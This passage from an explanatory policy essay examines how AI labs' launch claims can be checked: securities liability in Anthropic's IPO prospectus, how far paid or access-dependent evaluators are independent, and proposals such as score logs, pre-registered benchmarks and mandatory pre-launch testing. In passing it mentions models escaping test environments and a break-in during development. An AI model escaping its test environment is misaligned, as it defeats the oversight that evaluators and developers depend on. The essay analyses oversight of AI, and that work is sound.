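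The most relevant laws on understated danger are newer. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving officials misleading information. Neither law penalizes a lab for understating a model's coding ability in a launch post.

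### What a prospectus changes

Anthropic has been listed on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, but OpenAI is not listed. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at $81.3 billion, more than any earlier offering. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June, according to AP (2026), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that it had postponed its offering. OpenAI was still trying to raise money privately, but had cut its target from $30 billion in September to up to $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it expected.

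According to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, American law bans a company that is going public from making any offers until it has filed publicly, and it counts publicity that warms up the market as an offer. In June, Anthropic announced its confidential draft in a few sentences that named the rule allowing the announcement and did not mention its models. After a public filing, a company can make written offers only through the prospectus, the document that describes the business to investors. Anthropic (2026) repeated this limit when it filed on 26 October.

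Product launches can continue, because SEC rules let an unlisted company keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives customers, though not forecasts. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, between its filing and its first day of trading. The rule may partly explain why the launch post began with the subdued "We've upgraded", though a point release might have opened quietly anyway. Interviews are riskier. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 offering, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus so that it would be liable for the contents.

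Liability is much stricter for a prospectus than for a launch post. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, or leaves out something the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence except that something else caused the loss. Directors and underwriting banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully, so they have a reason to check every claim. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC hasn't judged whether the document is accurate.

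Buyers can generally recover only the amount by which the shares' value later falls below the offer price. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83, so buyers could claim nearly $1 billion for each dollar the price falls below that. But the shares opened well above $83, which protects the company for a while, because they would have to fall about 26% from their opening price before such a claim was worth anything.

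Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document Anthropic produced under these rules. One risk is that the company's models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

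Legal liability for a prospectus discourages a company from understating a danger to shareholders, but does almost nothing to discourage exaggerating one. A company can be liable for leaving out a risk that later materializes, but hardly ever for listing one that doesn't, so its lawyers have every reason to list them all. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words to do so, although nobody thinks its product will end humanity. The State of AI, a news site, is therefore only half right that Anthropic's warnings have become more serious. It argues that for years the company risked little by making them and they set it apart from its rivals, but that management now makes them under legal liability.

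The danger also has to matter to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, found that extinction comes up only briefly in the filing and that models that don't behave as intended are treated mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thought Anthropic seemed to be playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Investors might dislike either, so a company selling shares has a motive to soften both. But this is one reader's impression of a very long text.

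He also understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow its research only if the whole industry did. On 30 November, eleven days after listing, the company postponed its main training run on its own. Investors could sue over the difference only if the company already planned the delay when it sold the shares, because liability depends on what was true at the time.

### Who pays the testers, and what they can publish

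Independent tests are the fastest check on a launch post, and the only one discussed here that can reveal an understated danger before anyone is hurt. Their value depends on how independent the testers are.

Few testers are independent of the companies they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. LMArena has sold evaluation services to labs since September 2025. METR has refused payment from labs for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. The government funds Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute relies on the labs' voluntary cooperation for access.

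Controlling access to its models gives a lab power over evaluators even when it doesn't pay them. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that testing was voluntary, that companies controlled how it was done, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and described how they can close researchers' accounts or block requests that would expose a problem. Software companies have gone further. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering tests of Oracle's database in the 1980s, Oracle began forbidding customers to publish test results without permission.

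Testers who get early access usually sign confidentiality agreements. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, a condition it said it had not accepted for its other published reports. That report came out the day GPT-5 launched. Epoch AI, which needed no permission to test the public version of o3, published its results two days after that model's release. The British institute's report on its hardest simulated network appeared nearly three months after Astra went on sale. By then most buyers and journalists had made up their minds about Astra, though officials may not have.

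In September 2026 the heads of several labs promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators had often received only the finished model shortly before release, so they couldn't have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models and it would benefit from deeper access, but the argument is sound. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz similarly writes that the labs deserve credit for disclosing the recent escapes from test environments, but that nobody outside could have discovered or verified what happened.

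The first results are mixed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this but pointed out that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Aswad (2026), writing in *Just Security*, questioned whether Anthropic's version would produce meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*).

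The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes the problem. An evaluator working inside the company may see everything but be unable to publish the one number that contradicts the launch post, while an outsider with an ordinary account sees much less but can publish all of it. The outsider is often more useful for checking exaggeration. Detecting understatement requires someone to see the internal test records, so it matters a great deal what the insider is allowed to say.

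AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the terms of their access, have no other significant business with the labs, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's more detailed standard has many gaps. He imagines an evaluator who is testing a lab run by his sister and gets a job offer from her during the work. By his reading, the standard's check on employment misses pending job offers, and no rule can stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will mean no invitation next time. He is right about that worry, and only a duty on labs to admit testers they didn't choose would remove it. A ban on pending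 job offers would be easy to add, but the field is so small that a strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests.

Governments can also hinder outside testing. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure American systems first, and that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The security aim is reasonable, but the American tests are classified while the British institute publishes many of its results, so the request puts the less informative check first. British testing of American models did continue, and the institute reported on GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

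### Four proposed rules

The proposal that takes the least work is a public log of changed scores. If OpenAI had kept one for Astra, readers would have known when each number moved and why, without a journalist comparing archived copies. A log would also have recorded the deletion of "not a frontier model" from the GPT-4.5 system card, so it would cover changes in either direction. But it also penalizes companies for correcting mistakes, and a lab that fears an embarrassing entry may leave a known error alone. Nor would a log show re-runs done before publication. Even so, keeping one would take almost no work.

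Fixed test settings would do more. Every model in a row of the table would get the same harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts, or the company would note the differences in the table. A company would also have to test for dangerous abilities with settings at least as strong as those behind its advertised scores. Labs reply that a single harness favours the models that suit it, and Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that effect can be. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, answers most of this objection, but it costs more because testers have to run an expensive benchmark twice. A big lab can easily afford that, but a university group releasing a model can't.

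The third proposal is for labs to commit, before testing, to publishing their results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so that failed trials can't be quietly dropped. An AI lab could likewise name twenty benchmarks before testing and publish all twenty scores. But a lab can run a benchmark in an afternoon and then commit only to the tests it has already done well on, whereas nobody can secretly finish a drug trial before registering it. A fixed list would also leave out new abilities that the lab discovers later.

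The promise would mean more if the lab couldn't run the test by itself. In August 2026, Google DeepMind described a trial of such an arrangement in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial used cryptographically secure computing environments meant to hide the questions from the developer and the inside of the model from the tester. This would stop a lab from rehearsing, but the lab could still leave the result out of its launch post, so the arrangement works only if the lab also promises to publish.

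The most ambitious proposal is to require independent tests before launch. Readers would then see the independent score on the same day as the company's, when it matters most, and officials would know about a dangerous ability before the public could use it. Labs object that testing causes delays and that each tester is another possible leak, which is a serious concern for a model that can break into networks. Testers may also receive an unfinished version, as METR did with GPT-4.5, so their score may not describe the product on sale. And if a company can't launch until the testers finish, it will press them to finish quickly.
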